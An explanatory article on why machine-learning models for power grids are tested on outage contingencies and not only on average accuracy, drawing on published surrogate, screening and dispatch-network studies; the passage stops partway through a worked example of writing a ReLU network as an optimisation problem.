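# Testing machine-learning models for critical infrastructure on contingencies instead of average accuracy

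## What average accuracy measures and what a contingency is

Contingency testing means checking a system against specified events that disturb it, such as the loss of a power line, a generator or a sensor. Electricity grid operators have long done this. Researchers who train machine-learning models to predict or control grids, data networks and vehicles usually report a model's average performance on data that come mostly from ordinary operation. Critics argue that a model can have an excellent average and still fail in the few hours when failure is most harmful. How far they are right depends on the test data and on what stands between the model's output and the equipment.

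### Held-out data and the average

Before training a model, the developer sets aside part of the data as a held-out test set. These data play no part in training, so the model's error on them is a fair estimate of its error on new data, as long as the new data come from the same source.

Bugaje, Cremer and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting decision trees for power system security assessment*, give a typical example. They wanted to predict whether a grid would stay stable after a fault on one of its lines. On a standard test grid they generated 12,000 operating conditions, simulated 22 line faults on each (264,000 simulations in all) and labelled every outcome stable or unstable. They then trained decision trees, which reach a label through a chain of yes-or-no questions about measured quantities, on three quarters of the data, and tested them on the remaining quarter. The test error is the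 share of wrong labels:

test error = (missed alarms + false alarms) / all test cases

A missed alarm is a dangerous case that the model labels safe, and a false alarm is a safe case that it labels dangerous. When a model predicts a number instead of a label, developers commonly average the squared differences between predicted and true values. Average-case accuracy is a score that counts every test case equally, whether the model predicts labels or numbers.

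The trees are surrogate models, which are learned models used in place of a physical calculation because they are faster. For the French transmission grid, computing one data point took 56 seconds on a cluster, while a trained tree made a prediction on a laptop in under a hundredth of a second.

A learned controller chooses actions for a running system, such as which line to switch or how hard to brake. A surrogate's error, by comparison, does no harm until somebody acts on it. A tester can fix all of a surrogate's test cases in advance, but not a controller's, because each action changes the situation in which the controller must choose next. The tester therefore has to run the controller, normally in a simulator, and average the results over whole runs.

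### Buses, lines and the loss of one component

An electricity grid is a graph. Its nodes are buses, the points where lines meet and where generators and loads connect, and its edges are the transmission lines. AC power flow is the calculation of the voltages and line currents from the loads, the generation and the wiring. For the active power at bus i, the part of the power that does useful work, Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, give the equation

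Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σₖ Vₖ [Gᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ) + Bᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ)]

Here V is the size of the voltage at a bus, θ is its phase angle, and G and B describe the electrical connection between buses i and k. A second equation of the same form covers reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage. Ohm's law then gives the line currents. Engineers traditionally solve the system with the Newton-Raphson method, which starts from a guess and corrects it step by step until the equations balance. The error is negligible, but the computation slows down as the grid grows. Dogoulis and colleagues cite a machine-learning surrogate that runs about 145 times faster on large grids.

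Current heats a line, and above its thermal limit the line may sag or suffer damage. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the North American blackout of 2003, lists two basic concepts of reliable operation as respecting thermal limits and staying reliable after the loss of a key generator or line. When a line drops out, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines according to the power-flow equations. If that overloads a second line, protective equipment may disconnect it too, which pushes more power onto a third. This can happen faster than any operator can react, so operators have to arrange the grid beforehand to withstand the loss of a line or generator.

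The N-1 criterion, as defined in the European Union's 2017 regulation on the operation of transmission systems, requires the elements still in service after a contingency to cope with the new situation within operational security limits. Rules and lists determine what counts as a contingency. N-k extends the criterion to the loss of k components at once, and the number of cases then grows very quickly. A grid with 186 lines has 186 single outages, 17,205 double outages and more than a million triple outages, each with its own power flow to solve. A full check must also cover how the grid moves to its new steady state. Bugaje and colleagues explain that this state may lie within all limits and the grid may still fail to reach it, because the generators lose step with one another on the way. Checking for this requires a simulation over time for every contingency and every operating condition.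 Contingency analysis is therefore the calculation that operators would most like a surrogate to speed up.

### Three numbers for one model

Let x stand for an operating condition, including which components are in service. Let P describe how often each condition occurs in operation, and let ℓ(x) be the loss that the model causes at x. For a controller, x fixes the conditions of one run and ℓ(x) is the loss over that run. Testers can then ask for three different quantities:

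mean loss = E[ℓ(x)], with x drawn from P; estimated as (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ) over n test cases

failure probability = Pr[ℓ(x) > c], with x drawn from P and c the loss that counts as failure

maximum loss = max ℓ(x), over all x in a stated set S

The mean loss is the right guide for someone who will use the model many times, bears the losses in proportion and has measured them properly. It cannot show where the losses fall. If contingencies make up a share q of operation, then

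mean loss = (1 − q) × mean loss in normal operation + q × mean loss in contingencies

Suppose q is one in a thousand and the model's loss is a hundred times larger in contingencies than in normal operation. The overall mean loss is then about 10 per cent higher than the mean in normal operation. A developer could easily attribute a difference of that size to the choice of training settings.

The failure probability is itself an average, of a quantity that is 1 when the run fails and 0 when it does not. It requires a decision about what counts as failure, so a thousand trivial errors are no longer averaged together with one blackout. It still depends on P, and it treats all failures beyond the threshold c alike, however severe. Estimating it also takes many runs. If n independent runs produce no failure, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability is below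 about 3/n. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million runs by plain sampling therefore takes about three million runs without a failure.

The maximum loss does not depend on P, so it ignores how rare a condition is. This is an advantage when nobody knows the frequencies and a drawback when the worst case is extremely unlikely. For a finite list of contingencies at given operating conditions, the tester can compute the loss for each one and take the largest. A continuous range of loads contains infinitely many cases, so finding the maximum becomes an optimisation problem. In both cases, the result depends on the choice of S and does not cover events outside it.

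The three can diverge widely. For example, two models each run for 10,000 hours, and a component is out for 10 of those hours. An error carries a penalty of 1 in a normal hour and 1,000 in an outage hour.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 9,990 normal hours | 20 | 60 |
| Errors in 10 outage hours | 8 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.72% | 99.40% |
| Total cost of errors | 8,020 | 60 |
| Share of hours with an error that costs 1,000 | 0.08% | none observed |
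| Largest single loss observed | 1,000 | 1 |

Model A makes fewer than half as many errors as model B, but does much worse on every measure that accounts for the cost of those errors. The ranking depends on the cost ratio, but is not very sensitive to it. If an error in an outage hour costs r times as much as an error in a normal hour, A's errors cost 20 + 8r and B's cost 60, so B is the better model when r exceeds 5.

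The evidence for B is weakest in the ten outage hours. If those hours are treated as independent trials, ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of up to 26 per cent in outages. At that rate, B's expected cost would be about 2,650 instead of 60. That is still a third of A's, but the zero in the table does not prove that B is safe.

### The argument, premise by premise

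The case against average accuracy rests on four empirical premises, none of which holds everywhere: test data mirror ordinary operation, contingencies are rare in such data, losses concentrate in contingencies, and a model's errors can grow during contingencies. If all four hold, a good average is weak evidence about the losses that matter most, and model A is a realistic possibility.

Much of the work on surrogates uses test data that mirror ordinary operation. Dogoulis and colleagues built their intact-grid cases by drawing loads from a narrow normal distribution around the nominal values, and the pretrained models they examined had been trained only on intact grids. Bugaje and colleagues warn that a database extrapolated from historical records may be biased towards secure conditions, because grids are usually secure.

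In research on contingency screening, contingencies make up a far larger share of the data than they do in operation, so they count for more in the average. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for the Fast Identification of Contingency Cases* (2020) uses all single-outage cases on three synthetic grids over a year, at steps of 5 or 15 minutes, which takes over 12 million power flows. The test set in *Anticipating contingengies in power grids using fast neural net screening* (2018) holds 25 states of a 118-bus grid, each with all its single and double outages, or roughly 435,000 cases.

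Average accuracy can still mislead, because it weights all outages equally and most outages in a well-run grid are harmless. In the 22 trees that Bugaje and colleagues trained on simulated faults, missed alarms made up a larger share of a tree's errors the more the stable cases outnumbered the unstable ones. Minimising the plain error rate leads to this result almost automatically, since the few unstable cases contribute little to that rate.

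Any particular contingency is rare, but a large grid usually has some component out of service. The French grid in Bugaje and colleagues' study has 1,955 lines and 798 transformers. If each were out for one thousandth of the time, independently of the others (an assumption for illustration), at least one would be out 94 per cent of the time. Power plants are out far more often than one thousandth of the time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main grids, put the forced outage rate of conventional generation at 9.2 per cent for 2025, against a historical norm that rarely exceeds 8, as Utility Dive reported. Real records from a large grid therefore contain plenty of outages, but very few examples of each combination of outage and load. A simulated data set that starts from the intact grid contains no outages unless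 its maker adds them.

In bad years, losses are extremely concentrated in a few days. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) scores every day by a severity index that combines lost load, lost generation and lost transmission. On 15 February 2021, during a severe cold spell, the lost-load component reached 19.77 points, a fifth of the year's total of 96.6. Between 2020 and 2024, operators deliberately cut off customers to save the rest of the system for about 150 hours in total, a third of one per cent of the period. Nearly half of those hours came during the same cold spell. There were no such hours in 2023 and less than half an hour in 2024, and the ten most severe days of 2024 together accounted for only about 14 per cent of that year's lost-load points.

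The same figures show a problem with replacing the average with an N-1 test, because the worst days involve many components failing at once from a common cause. At the low point of Hurricane Helene, in September 2024, 333 transmission elements were out simultaneously, and weather caused 61 of the 62 large transmission events that NERC counted over the five years. Operators who follow the N-1 criterion run the system so that losing any one component does not interrupt service to customers, so the remaining losses come from events beyond that criterion. A model should therefore have to pass on every single-component outage, but such a test does not cover the most damaging events.

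The damage an event does is also different from the damage a model's error adds to it. A hurricane brings down lines whether or not anyone's prediction was right, and NERC's figures measure only the total damage. The case for testing on contingencies depends on a wrong output doing more harm during a contingency, or when one is imminent, than at other times. Bugaje and colleagues argue that a missed alarm can end in a blackout, whereas a false alarm leads to much cheaper precautions, such as moving generation from one plant to another. Their reasoning is persuasive about which error is worse, but they are cautious about how much worse, since the cost of an outage varies with the disturbance and the load at the time.

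In power flow, a model's errors can grow in a contingency because the loss of a line changes the G and B terms in the equations. A surrogate fitted to the intact grid has learned the solution of one set of equations, but after the outage the right answer is the solution of another. The Newton-Raphson method solves the new set, and its error stays near zero. The learned models that Dogoulis and colleagues tested mostly had errors ten to a hundred times larger after a line loss. Those models had no outages in their training data, so whether a given model's errors grow, and by how much, has to be measured.

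### When the argument fails

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow when wrong outputs never reach the grid. The clearest case is when a physical solver checks every output of a surrogate model before anyone acts on it. Errors then waste only computing time, and average accuracy is a sensible measure of how much time the model saves. But checking every output loses most of the speed the operator wanted from the model, so practical schemes check only some outputs.

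*A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) tests how few cases need to be simulated to find a classifier's errors. On a 6-bus grid with 3,000 combinations of operating condition and contingency, simulating 104 of them was enough to find every wrong prediction. On the French grid, with 11 contingencies and 16,500 combinations, the unchecked classifiers were wrong in 1,093 cases, and the paper's method reduced the remaining risk much faster than checks guided by a standard classifier. These results are encouraging, but knowing that no errors remained after 104 simulations requires the true answer for all 3,000 cases. An operator would not have those answers and would have to decide when to stop checking without them.

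*Anticipating contingencies in power grids using fast neural net screening* uses a neural network to pick out the contingencies that look dangerous and a simulator to compute the flows for those. On the 118-bus grid, this was fifty times faster than simulating all single outages, at the same residual risk, and the time saved could be spent on double outages. A large error in a predicted current does no harm if the contingency still reaches the simulator, but a dangerous contingency that the network ranks too low is never simulated. The network should therefore be judged by the proportion of dangerous contingencies it misses, and the average error of its predicted flows is nearly irrelevant.

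The argument also loses its force against an average that already takes account of consequences. For a classifier of stable and unstable cases, Bugaje and colleagues minimise an expected cost, which in words is

expected cost = share of stable cases × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + share of unstable cases × missed-alarm rate × cost of a missed alarm

This cost-weighted measure is still a mean over a held-out test set, but it can rank two models quite differently from the error rate. In the example of models A and B, the weighting is applied between the accuracy row and the cost row. Bugaje and colleagues assumed that a missed alarm costs twice as much as a false one and adjusted the score at which each tree classifies a case as stable to reflect this. The share of missed alarms fell markedly, but it remained higher for trees whose training data contained few unstable cases. The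 researchers concede that cost-sensitive methods can never fully correct this difference.

The costs are guesses, but the ranking of models may stay the same even when those guesses are quite wrong. When Bugaje and colleagues changed the cost ratio by 20 per cent in either direction, the expected costs of two competing trees shifted but their order stayed the same. In the example above, any ratio over 5 favours model B, so B is the better choice whether the true ratio is 500 or 2,000. At a ratio of 2, model A, the more accurate one, would be better, with a cost of 36 against 60.

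The more serious limit on reweighting is that outages are scarce. With ten outage hours in the test, one more error changes the total by 1,000, so the weighted average depends almost entirely on a few cases and will vary widely from one test set to the next. The remedy is to collect or simulate many more contingencies than would occur in operation, then correct for their true frequency where it is known. Reweighting cannot help if the test set comes only from the intact grid, because there are no outages to weight.

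## Grid prediction models tested after a line is lost

Dogoulis and colleagues measured the error of five surrogate power-flow models on an intact grid, then removed one randomly chosen line and measured the error again. Three of the models are versions of PowerFlowNet, a graph neural network. It keeps a list of numbers for every bus, repeatedly updates each list using those of the neighbouring buses, and outputs the power and voltage at each bus. The other two are versions of ResNet, a network of stacked layers that outputs the line currents directly.

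The researchers tested PowerFlowNet and ResNet on two standard grids, with 14 and 118 buses. Both models had been trained only on intact grids. The researchers used PowerFlowNet as its developers had trained it and trained ResNet themselves on 10,000 cases. They then tested the models on 2,000 intact cases and 2,000 cases with one line out, measuring the mean squared error of the currents against Newton-Raphson solutions.

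On the 14-bus grid, the lowest error rose from 0.051 to 1.467, and the large PowerFlowNet had the lowest error in both tests. On the 118-bus grid, the lowest error rose from 0.113 to 4.184, but a different model had the lowest error in each test.

| Model, 118-bus grid | Error, intact | Error, one line out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerFlowNet, large | 0.363 | 8.293 | 23 |
| PowerFlowNet, medium | 0.184 | 4.184 | 23 |
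| PowerFlowNet, small | 0.415 | 7.249 | 17 |
| ResNet, medium | 0.594 | 4.536 | 8 |
| ResNet, small | 0.113 | 7.897 | 70 |

The small ResNet scores best on the intact grid but ranks fourth of five once a line is out, while the medium ResNet rises from last to second. A developer who chose by average accuracy would therefore pick the wrong model here, though the 14-bus result shows that this does not always happen.

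The ratios overstate how much the errors grew because the score squares each error. A ratio of 70 in squared error means the typical error in a current grew about eightfold, and a ratio of 8 means it nearly tripled. The test on the intact grid was also easy because loads stayed close to their nominal values, which kept the error low and inflated the ratios.

The outage score is itself an average over random outages, so it would not reveal very large errors on a few lines. Dogoulis and colleagues also did not compare the predicted currents with thermal limits, so the results do not show how many overloads a model would have missed. A small error on a line near its limit may be more harmful than a large one on a lightly loaded line. The experiment tests the use of an intact-grid model outside its range, so it does not show what the same kind of model could learn.

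### Which line is lost, and what retraining does

Dogoulis and colleagues also examined whether the position of the lost line matters. Using the large PowerFlowNet, they compared outages of lines at the bus with the most lines with outages elsewhere. On the 14-bus grid, the error was 1.632 for outages at that bus and 1.297 for the others. On the 118-bus grid, it was 8.491 and 7.526. When they repeated the comparison for a bus with a median number of lines, the error rose from 4.864 to 6.503 on the 118-bus grid and fell from 1.325 to 1.244 on the 14-bus grid.

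They conclude that losing a line at a well-connected bus harms the predictions more, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. On the 118-bus grid, the relative rise in error was larger at the median bus (34 per cent) than at the best-connected one (13 per cent). The figures are also hard to reconcile with the main result. Both errors for the median bus on that grid are well below the model's overall outage error of 8.293, which is impossible if the two groups together make up the test set.

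Retraining had a much clearer effect. When outages made up 1 per cent of the training cases, the large PowerFlowNet's outage error on the 14-bus grid fell from 1.467 to 0.141, and at 10 per cent it fell to 0.078. LeapNet, which has a separate module for changes in the wiring, reached 0.067. According to the table's caption, these errors cover single and double outages on both grids, but according to the paper's text they cover only single outages on the 14-bus grid. The text is more likely to be right, because the table has only one figure for each model and setting.

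The 14-bus grid has only 20 lines. If the training set still held 10,000 cases, it had about 50 outage examples for each line when outages made up 10 per cent of the cases, and about five when they made up 1 per cent. The test cases would then have combined new loads with outages that were already in the training data. A large grid has many thousands of possible double outages, so a model will inevitably be tested or used on some that were absent from its training data.

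### A larger collection of outages

*PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) tests that situation directly. Its dataset contains 859,800 solved power-flow cases on six grids of 14 to 2,000 buses, with zero, one or two components (lines or generators) out of service. Loads and generator settings also vary far more widely than in most earlier datasets. Of the six earlier datasets the paper compares with its own, two include single outages and none includes double outages.

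PF∆ also contains cases near the limit of what the grid can carry. The researchers produced them by raising the power injected and consumed step by step, solving the power flow each time, until they reached the point beyond which no solution exists. At that point, the voltage in a real grid can collapse. These near-infeasible cases are difficult for the Newton-Raphson method too.

The score does not depend on a stored answer. At each bus, the power flowing in must equal the power flowing out, so the researchers inserted a model's predictions into the power-flow equations and measured what was left over:

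mismatch at a bus = √(Δp² + Δq²)

Here Δp and Δq are the imbalances in active and reactive power, in per unit. The researchers report both the mean mismatch and the largest one. They trained three graph neural networks on 54,000 cases each for the 118-bus grid. CANOS-PF, their adaptation of a model first designed for optimal power flow, was the most accurate. Its results depend heavily on what the training set contained.

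| CANOS-PF trained on | Intact | One out | Two out | Near-infeasible | Largest mismatch, one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact grid only | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 240 |
| intact grid and single outages | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.75 | 9.1 |
| intact grid, single and double outages | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.72 | 6.9 |
| the same, with half the cases at or near infeasibility | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 14 |
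| only cases at or near infeasibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 51 |

The top row shows the same pattern that Dogoulis and colleagues found, on more varied data and with an error that is not squared. CANOS-PF's mean mismatch grew 26-fold when one component was lost. The mismatch grew much less for the other two models, from 0.32 to 0.52 for PowerFlowNet and from 0.53 to 0.68 for GNS-S, largely because it was already high on the intact grid. CANOS-PF was by far the best of the three on the intact grid but no better than either of the others after an outage. Rivera and colleagues suspect that its built-in formulas, which derive line flows from the predicted voltages, amplify any error in those voltages.

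Training on single outages removed most of the deterioration, and it helped with double outages too. The mean mismatch with two components out fell from 0.56 to 0.077 without any double outages in the training data, and adding them reduced it only slightly more, to 0.063. This is better evidence for retraining than the 14-bus experiment, because the model had to handle combinations it had not trained on. But the intact-grid mismatch rose from 0.027 to 0.038, so a developer who tuned for intact-grid accuracy would have rejected the model that handled outages better.

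Even after training on all three kinds of case, the largest mismatch under a single outage (last column) was 6.9 per unit, over a hundred times the mean of 0.056. On the customary base of 100 megavolt-amperes, that is 690 megavolt-amperes at one bus, comparable to the output of a large generating unit. An operator who saw only the mean would have no warning of an error that large.

Filling half the training set with cases at or near the limit of feasibility cut the error on near-infeasible cases from 0.72 to 0.43, but tripled the error on the intact grid. None of the training sets produced a model that was accurate on both.

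Even this test leaves out the worst outages. Rivera and colleagues kept a case only if their solver found a solution, so the data exclude any outage after which the grid has no stable operating point. This is the most important outcome for an operator to predict, and the researchers call detecting such cases an open problem. PF∆ is close to a contingency suite, but it has no pass mark and does not count overloads. As with any public test, developers may also tune their models to it over time.

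The results also cast doubt on the promised speed. PowerFlowNet, the fastest of the three models, ran about five times faster than Newton-Raphson, well short of the 145-fold gain that Dogoulis and colleagues cite. CANOS-PF was slower than Newton-Raphson under single outages on the 118-bus grid, with a reported runtime of 36 milliseconds against 16. The comparison is rough because the learned models ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a CPU. It also favours the solver because it leaves out the cases in which the solver failed. Starting from a standard guess with all voltages equal, Newton-Raphson converged in only 65.7 per cent of the 118-bus cases. When it did converge, its mismatch was a few millionths of a unit, far smaller than that of any learned model.

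### Using an intact-grid model after an outage

A model can also handle outages without being trained on them. Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, trained a network on the intact grid alone and used the power-flow equations to account for the missing line.

Suppose the line between buses m and n is out. The rest of the grid behaves exactly as if the line were still there, provided that one adds at each end the power that the line would draw from that bus. The additions cancel the line's effect. The outage thus becomes a change in the inputs at two buses, and the wiring in the equations stays the same. The difficulty is that the power to add depends on the voltages after the outage, which are what the operator wants to find. The method therefore works by repetition:

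vₜ₊₁ = F(c + δ(vₜ))

Here F is the trained network, c contains the specified loads and generator settings, vₜ is the current estimate of the voltages, and δ(vₜ) is the correction at the two ends of the line. Each round computes the correction from the latest voltages, then runs the network on the corrected inputs to get new voltages. This repeats until the voltages stop changing.

The estimates will stop changing if each round brings any two estimates closer together by a fixed factor below one. Rahman and colleagues derived an upper limit on that factor for each line. The limit grows with the line's admittance, a measure of how easily it conducts, and with the network's sensitivity to inputs at the line's two ends. They tested the method on outages of the 177 lines whose loss does not split the 118-bus grid. In the abstract they claim that the condition holds for all tested outages, but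 in the body of the paper they except three lines. The calculation converged within 50 rounds for all 177 lines, including those three, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

This certificate covers convergence but not accuracy. The voltages would settle on the true state after the outage if F were an exact solver, but with a learned F they settle on a state that reflects F's errors and may be some way from the true one. Rahman and colleagues checked accuracy separately on 17 outages spread across the range of the factor. Errors stayed close to the intact-grid level for most outages but grew noticeably for the lines with the highest factors. The paper reports these errors only as box plots and does not compare predicted flows with line limits.

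The method suggests that a model trained on the intact grid can still be useful after an outage, contrary to one reading of the earlier experiments. Its usefulness depends largely on whether the model has to learn the effect of a missing line or receives it from known physics. The practical gain is still small. For 17,700 cases, the method took 3.9 seconds on a graphics processor. An exact method that reuses part of the intact-grid calculation took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor, and Newton-Raphson took 8.7 seconds when it started from the intact-grid voltages. The researchers expect a larger advantage on larger grids, because the time needed for an exact solution grows faster than the time needed for a pass through the neural network.

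### Sorting outages into safe and dangerous

An operator who screens contingencies only needs to know which outages would overload a line or push a voltage out of range, not the current in every line. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for the Fast Identification of Contingency Cases* reports an accuracy of 97 to 98 per cent for this task, but the paper's own counts show that such a figure can be uninformative.

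The researchers trained a separate model for each outage, so no model was tested on a grid layout it had not trained on. They trained on a tenth of a year's cases and tested on the same year with 3 per cent of the renewable energy curtailed, a change absent from the training data. A classifier flagged a case as dangerous if its estimated probability of danger was above 0.2. The results below are for the classifier on the North American test grid, with nearly 7 million combinations of time and outage. The paper gives the counts for the two kinds of error, and the remaining counts are approximations derived from its error rates.

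| | Labelled dangerous | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | about 169,500 | 460 (missed alarms) | about 170,000 |
| Safe | 552,500 (false alarms) | about 6,234,000 | about 6,787,000 |

The classifier had an accuracy of 92.05 per cent and missed 0.27 per cent of the dangerous cases. Only about 2.4 per cent of all cases were dangerous, so a program that labelled every case safe would have a higher accuracy, about 97.6 per cent, but would miss every dangerous case.

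The same paper tested a second kind of model, which predicts the line loadings and raises an alarm when one exceeds 96 per cent of its limit. On this grid it missed no alarms and raised 213,010 false ones, fewer of each than the classifier. Its accuracy of 96.94 per cent was still below that of the program that never raises an alarm.

On the paper's two German test grids, 17 to 18 per cent of the cases were dangerous. Labelling every case safe would be only 82 to 83 per cent accurate there, so the models' accuracy of 97 to 98 per cent reflects skill. Accuracy cannot be interpreted without the share of dangerous cases, which is low for a well-run grid. *Anticipating contingengies in power grids using fast neural net screening* reports an estimate by French operators that about 1 per cent of single outages would be dangerous. Labelling every outage safe would then be about 99 per cent accurate.

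The missed-alarm rate is more informative, but zero missed alarms in 170,000 dangerous cases is weaker evidence than it would be if the cases were independent. They come from one year of data at five-minute steps, and neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so the effective number of separate trials is much smaller.

### What a missed alarm costs

A missed-alarm rate alone is not enough to choose a model either, since a program that labels everything dangerous never misses a dangerous case. The operator has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed alarm, whereas plain accuracy counts the two errors equally. In the confusion matrix above, the classifier raises 552,500 false alarms and catches about 169,500 dangerous cases that the program labelling everything safe would miss. The classifier is therefore the better choice if one missed alarm is worse than about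 3.3 false alarms.

The best alarm threshold depends on what the operator does after an alarm. If a solver checks every flagged case, each false alarm adds one power-flow calculation, which took about 4 milliseconds on the paper's hardware. Checking all 552,500 false alarms from a year of operation would take about 38 minutes, compared with almost eight hours to solve every case. Producing the training data takes another 48 minutes. This computing time is trivial compared with a possible overload that nobody has prepared for, so the operator should lower the threshold substantially. If an alarm instead leads directly to a change in generation, each false alarm costs money and the best threshold is higher.

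Developers can adjust the balance between missed and false alarms during training as well as by changing the threshold. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for the Fast Identification of Contingency Cases* describes a method that adds artificial dangerous cases by interpolating between real ones. On the North American grid, this cut missed alarms by 46 per cent and raised false alarms by 27 per cent. On one of the German grids, it cut missed alarms by only 10 per cent and raised false alarms by 11 per cent.

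Outages also differ in how likely they are. *Anticipating contingengies in power grids using fast neural net screening* defines the risk that remains after screening as a sum over the outages nobody simulated:

residual risk = Σ p(z) L(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outage z, and L(z) is 1 if the outage would overload a line and 0 otherwise. The paper assumes a probability of 0.0054 for each single outage and 0.000029 for each double outage. In its simulations of the 118-bus grid, 1.75 per cent of single outages and 4.22 per cent of double outages were dangerous. There are 186 single outages and 17,205 double ones, so single outages contribute about 0.018 to the total risk and double outages about 0.021. Although each double outage is nearly 200 times less likely than a single one, double outages together carry slightly more risk, so a screening model that covers only single outages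 misses more than half of the total.

The natural way to rank outages for simulation is to multiply each outage's probability by the model's estimate of its danger. When the researchers tried this, all single outages ranked above all double outages. The model slightly overestimated the danger of harmless single outages, and multiplying by their much larger probability moved them to the top. The researchers got better rankings when they weighted single outages by the logarithm of the probability ratio, about 5 instead of nearly 200. Even with correct costs and probabilities, the ranking can therefore be poor if the model's estimates are inaccurate near zero.

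### Ruling out missed alarms

Lowering a threshold makes missed alarms rarer but never proves that none remain. In *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that provably misses none. It takes the power injected at each bus and labels an operating point safe only if every outage on a list would leave all line flows within their limits.

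The proof uses the DC approximation of power flow, a simplified model in which line flows are linear in the power injections. Each line limit after each outage is then a linear inequality, aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ, where x is the list of injections. The truly safe points form a convex region with flat sides, so a straight line between two safe points never leaves it.

The output of an input-convex neural network is a convex function of its inputs. The designer ensures this by keeping the weights between hidden layers non-negative and using a suitable activation function. If the network labels a point safe when its output is zero or less, the points it labels safe form a convex region. There are no missed alarms (unsafe points labeled safe) exactly when this region lies inside the true safe region.

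To check this for a given limit j, a solver finds the largest value of aⱼ·x among the points that the network labels safe. The problem is convex, so the solver can find the true maximum, zⱼ. If zⱼ is no greater than bⱼ for every limit, the classifier has no missed alarms. If some zⱼ is too large, the designer computes

r = maxⱼ (zⱼ / bⱼ)

and replaces f(x) with f(rx). This shrinks the network's safe region by the factor r in every direction, until it fits inside the true region. Proofs of worst-case violation for dispatch networks also search for the most harmful input, but without this convenient geometry.

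Shrinking the region that a network classifies as safe only after training has finished can cause many safe points to trigger alarms. The test problem had 26 input dimensions, so a reduction of about a tenth in every direction (r = 1.1) removes more than 90 per cent of the region's volume. Christianson and colleagues therefore applied the shrinking at every step of the main training phase, so that the network learned a region that fits the true safe region with little shrinking.

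The method was tested on a 39-bus grid with double line outages, using 10,000 operating points for training and 2,000 for the final test. The input-convex networks had no missed alarms, as the proof guarantees, and gave false alarms on 2 to 5 per cent of safe points. Ordinary neural networks gave false alarms on only 0.5 to 1 per cent of safe points but missed 1 to 3 per cent of unsafe ones. Giving unsafe points more weight in training did not eliminate the missed alarms. The input-convex networks were 10 to 20 times faster than checking every limit.

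Whether the guarantee is worth the extra false alarms again depends on costs. Let u be the share of unsafe points, m the ordinary network's missed-alarm rate, and f₁ and f₂ the false-alarm rates of the ordinary and the input-convex network. The input-convex network has the lower expected cost if a missed alarm costs at least r times as much as a false one, where

r = (1 − u)(f₂ − f₁) / (u m)

At the midpoints of the reported ranges (m = 2 per cent, f₁ = 0.75 per cent and f₂ = 3.5 per cent), r is about 5.5 if a fifth of the points are unsafe and about 67 if one in fifty is. Avoiding each missed alarm therefore produces more false alarms when unsafe points are rarer. A ratio of 67 is still modest if a missed alarm would lead to a cascade of failures and a false alarm would only require a round of exact calculations.

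Christianson and colleagues also measured the effect on generation cost. When choosing the cheapest generator settings, they replaced the full list of limits with the neural network's safe region. Because this region is smaller than the true one, it excludes some cheap settings. Average generation cost rose by no more than 0.1 per cent, and about 1 per cent more of the demand cases had no permitted solution. The simplest network made the calculation nearly ten times faster.

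The guarantee holds only within the DC model, which ignores voltage limits and reactive power, so a point that the network correctly labels safe could still violate a limit in the real grid. Christianson and colleagues also left out outages that split the grid and those that were infeasible more than 90 per cent of the time, arguing that operators should handle them separately. The network raises a single alarm for the whole list of outages, so the operator still has to find out which one caused it. Extending the proof to AC power flow is difficult because the safe region there is generally not convex, and they leave that to future work.

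## Dispatch networks tested for their worst input

Dispatch networks sit closer to the equipment than models that predict line currents, because their outputs are the generator settings themselves. They imitate optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits. Under the DC approximation, this calculation is a linear program:

minimise Σ cᵢgᵢ

subject to: total generation = total load; every gᵢ within the limits of generator i; the flow on every line within its limit

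Here gᵢ is the output of generator i and cᵢ is its cost per megawatt. A developer solves the program for many load patterns and trains a neural network to predict the generator settings directly from the loads. Training moves the predicted settings towards the optimum on average, but it does not force them to stay within the limits. The optimum normally lies on some of those limits, because a cheap generator runs at full output whenever it can, so even a small error in the wrong direction violates a limit.

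The worst-case violation is the largest breach of a limit across all load patterns in a stated range. For one common type of network, an optimisation solver can find it exactly.

### Writing a network as an optimisation problem

Most dispatch networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum ẑ of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs z = max(ẑ, 0). The unit is "off" when ẑ is negative and passes ẑ on unchanged when it is positive. Suppose ẑ always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A binary variable b, which is 0 or 1, then turns the unit into four linear inequalities:

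z ≥ ẑ, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u·b, z ≤ ẑ − l·(1 − b)

The inequalities reproduce the unit exactly. When b = 0, the third forces z to be zero, and the first then allows only ẑ ≤ 0. When b = 1, the fourth forces z to equal ẑ, and the second then allows only ẑ ≥ 0.

A made-up grid with a single load shows how the search works. The load d lies between 60 and 100 MW. A cheap generator can produce up to 80 MW, and an expensive one supplies the rest. The best setting for the cheap generator is therefore d as long as d is below 80, and 80 after that. Suppose training has produced this network of two units:

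z₁ = max(d, 0), z₂ = max(d − 82, 0), setting = z₁ − 0.9z₂

The bend comes 2 MW too late, and the line after it is not quite flat. The first unit's input is always positive in this range, so z₁ = d and the unit needs no binary variable. The second unit's input runs from −22 to 18, which gives

z₂ ≥ d − 82, z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 18b, z₂ ≤ d − 82 + 22(1 − b)

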